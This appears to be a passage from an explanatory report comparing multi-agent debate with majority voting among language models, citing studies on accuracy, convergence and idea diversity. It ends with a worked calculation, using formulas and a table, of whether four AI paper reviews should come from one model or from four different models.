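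*Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) proposed using different models in debates instead of copies of one. In the largest direct test, Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models. Each team debated for three rounds, producing nine answers. For comparison, the same three models each gave three separate answers, and a majority vote decided among the nine. Debate scored 88.4% and voting 89.4%. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it appeared again with a second set of problems.

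The debates corrected errors. When most members were wrong at first, mixed teams recovered 64% of the time, compared with 43% for teams made up of copies of one model. Nearly all the improvement came from the first round of reading the other answers. Voting on the same number of answers, without any model reading the others, improved results just as much.

Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that can make debate look worse than it is. In some debates among copies of a model, the transcript reached the model's memory limit, and the model returned empty answers that were counted as wrong. Allowing more room reduced debate's deficit in that comparison from 1.8 points to almost nothing.

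*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) compared mixed teams with teams made of copies of one model. Most mixed teams scored between the worst and the best single-model team, so mixing usually protected the user from a very bad choice of model but did not improve on the best choice. In one set of tests, the mixed team averaged 61.9, while the single-model teams ranged from 29.3 to 62.6.

Discussion can also hide doubt. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with copies of a small Llama model, all five members agreed on a wrong answer after debating 16.4% of questions. Five separate runs agreed on a wrong answer for only 2.4%, although the debate's final accuracy was about the same as that of a vote using similar resources. In Wei and colleagues' study, AI paper reviewers' scores also converged without becoming more accurate, and none of six remedies solved the problem. Even when members keep disagreeing, the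 majority may outvote those who are right. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) recorded 1,754 debates among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models. The final majority was right in 74.3% of them, and a minority had the right answer in another 10%.

In theory, panel members have more to gain from discussion when they hold different evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by dividing the clues to each four-option puzzle among five copies of the Llama model. The copies answered 7.7% of the puzzles correctly by voting and 18.2% by debate, both worse than the 25% expected from guessing. A single copy that saw all the clues got 92.5% right. Every copy mentioned all the clues that only it had in just 6% of the puzzles. Giving every reviewer the whole paper, its data and its code is therefore safer than dividing this material among reviewers and relying on discussion.

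On tasks with many good answers, discussion more clearly improves quality but also more clearly reduces variety. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), models from five families proposed ideas for two tasks. Compared with voting, debate raised the quality score from 79.2 to 85.6 on the first task and from 78.8 to 84.1 on the second. The measure of variety fell from 3.41 to 3.29 on the first and from 2.89 to 2.63 on the second.

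### How to spend four reviews

Suppose a reader can afford four AI reviews of a paper, and all models cost the same. The reader could run one model four times or four different models once each. The better choice depends on whether the reader wants a verdict, such as "the main result holds", or a list of faults.

The calculation assumes that each review gives the right verdict 80% of the time and finds 50% of the real faults. For error correlations, it uses Liu's averages of 0.68 between runs of one model and 0.47 between models from different families. These averages come from mathematics and science questions, so they are only a guess for reviews. Liu's statistical model assumes that items vary in difficulty just enough to produce the measured correlation.

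For a yes-or-no verdict, the fourth review turns out to be useless if a coin toss settles ties. With a 3–1 split, removing any one vote leaves the same winner, and with a 2–2 split, removing a random vote is itself a coin toss. Four votes are therefore exactly as accurate as three picked at random from them. With accuracy p and error correlation r, the model gives

A = p² + rp(1 − p)

B = A × (p(1 − r) + 2r) / (1 + r)

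accuracy of the majority = 3A − 2B

where A is the probability that two given reviewers are both right and B the probability that three are.

In a fault search, if each review misses a share m of the faults, and k = 1/r − 1, then

share missed by all four = m × (mk + 1)/(k + 1) × (mk + 2)/(k + 2) × (mk + 3)/(k + 3)

| Plan | Right verdicts | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 80% | 50% |
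| Four runs of one model | 80.6% | 65% |
| Four equally good models | 81.8% | 74% |
| Four weaker models (75% accuracy, 40% of faults each) | 76.8% | 64% |
| Four fully independent reviewers | 89.6% | 94% |

When a panel gives a verdict, four equally good models beat four runs of one model by about one percentage point, and this advantage disappears if the four models average just under 79% accuracy instead of 80%. When a panel searches for faults, the same difference in correlation is worth nine percentage points. The four models could each find as few as 41% of the faults and still match four runs of a model that finds 50%.

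The mixed panel's real advantage in a fault search could be larger, because the formula assumes that a model will find any fault if it runs often enough. Litvak's repeat runs on psychology papers found no additional errors. If that is typical, four runs of one model would stay at 50%. But the mixed panel's list will probably also contain more false alarms to check.

A reader who wants only a verdict often needs fewer than four reviews. Liu ran two models first and added the other two only when the first two disagreed. This method solved 95.6% of 500 mathematics problems correctly, the same as always using all four models, with an average of 2.2 runs per problem. On the harder 2024 competition, it averaged 3.2 runs. The method is less suitable for finding faults, because two reviewers can list the same faults and both miss the most important one.
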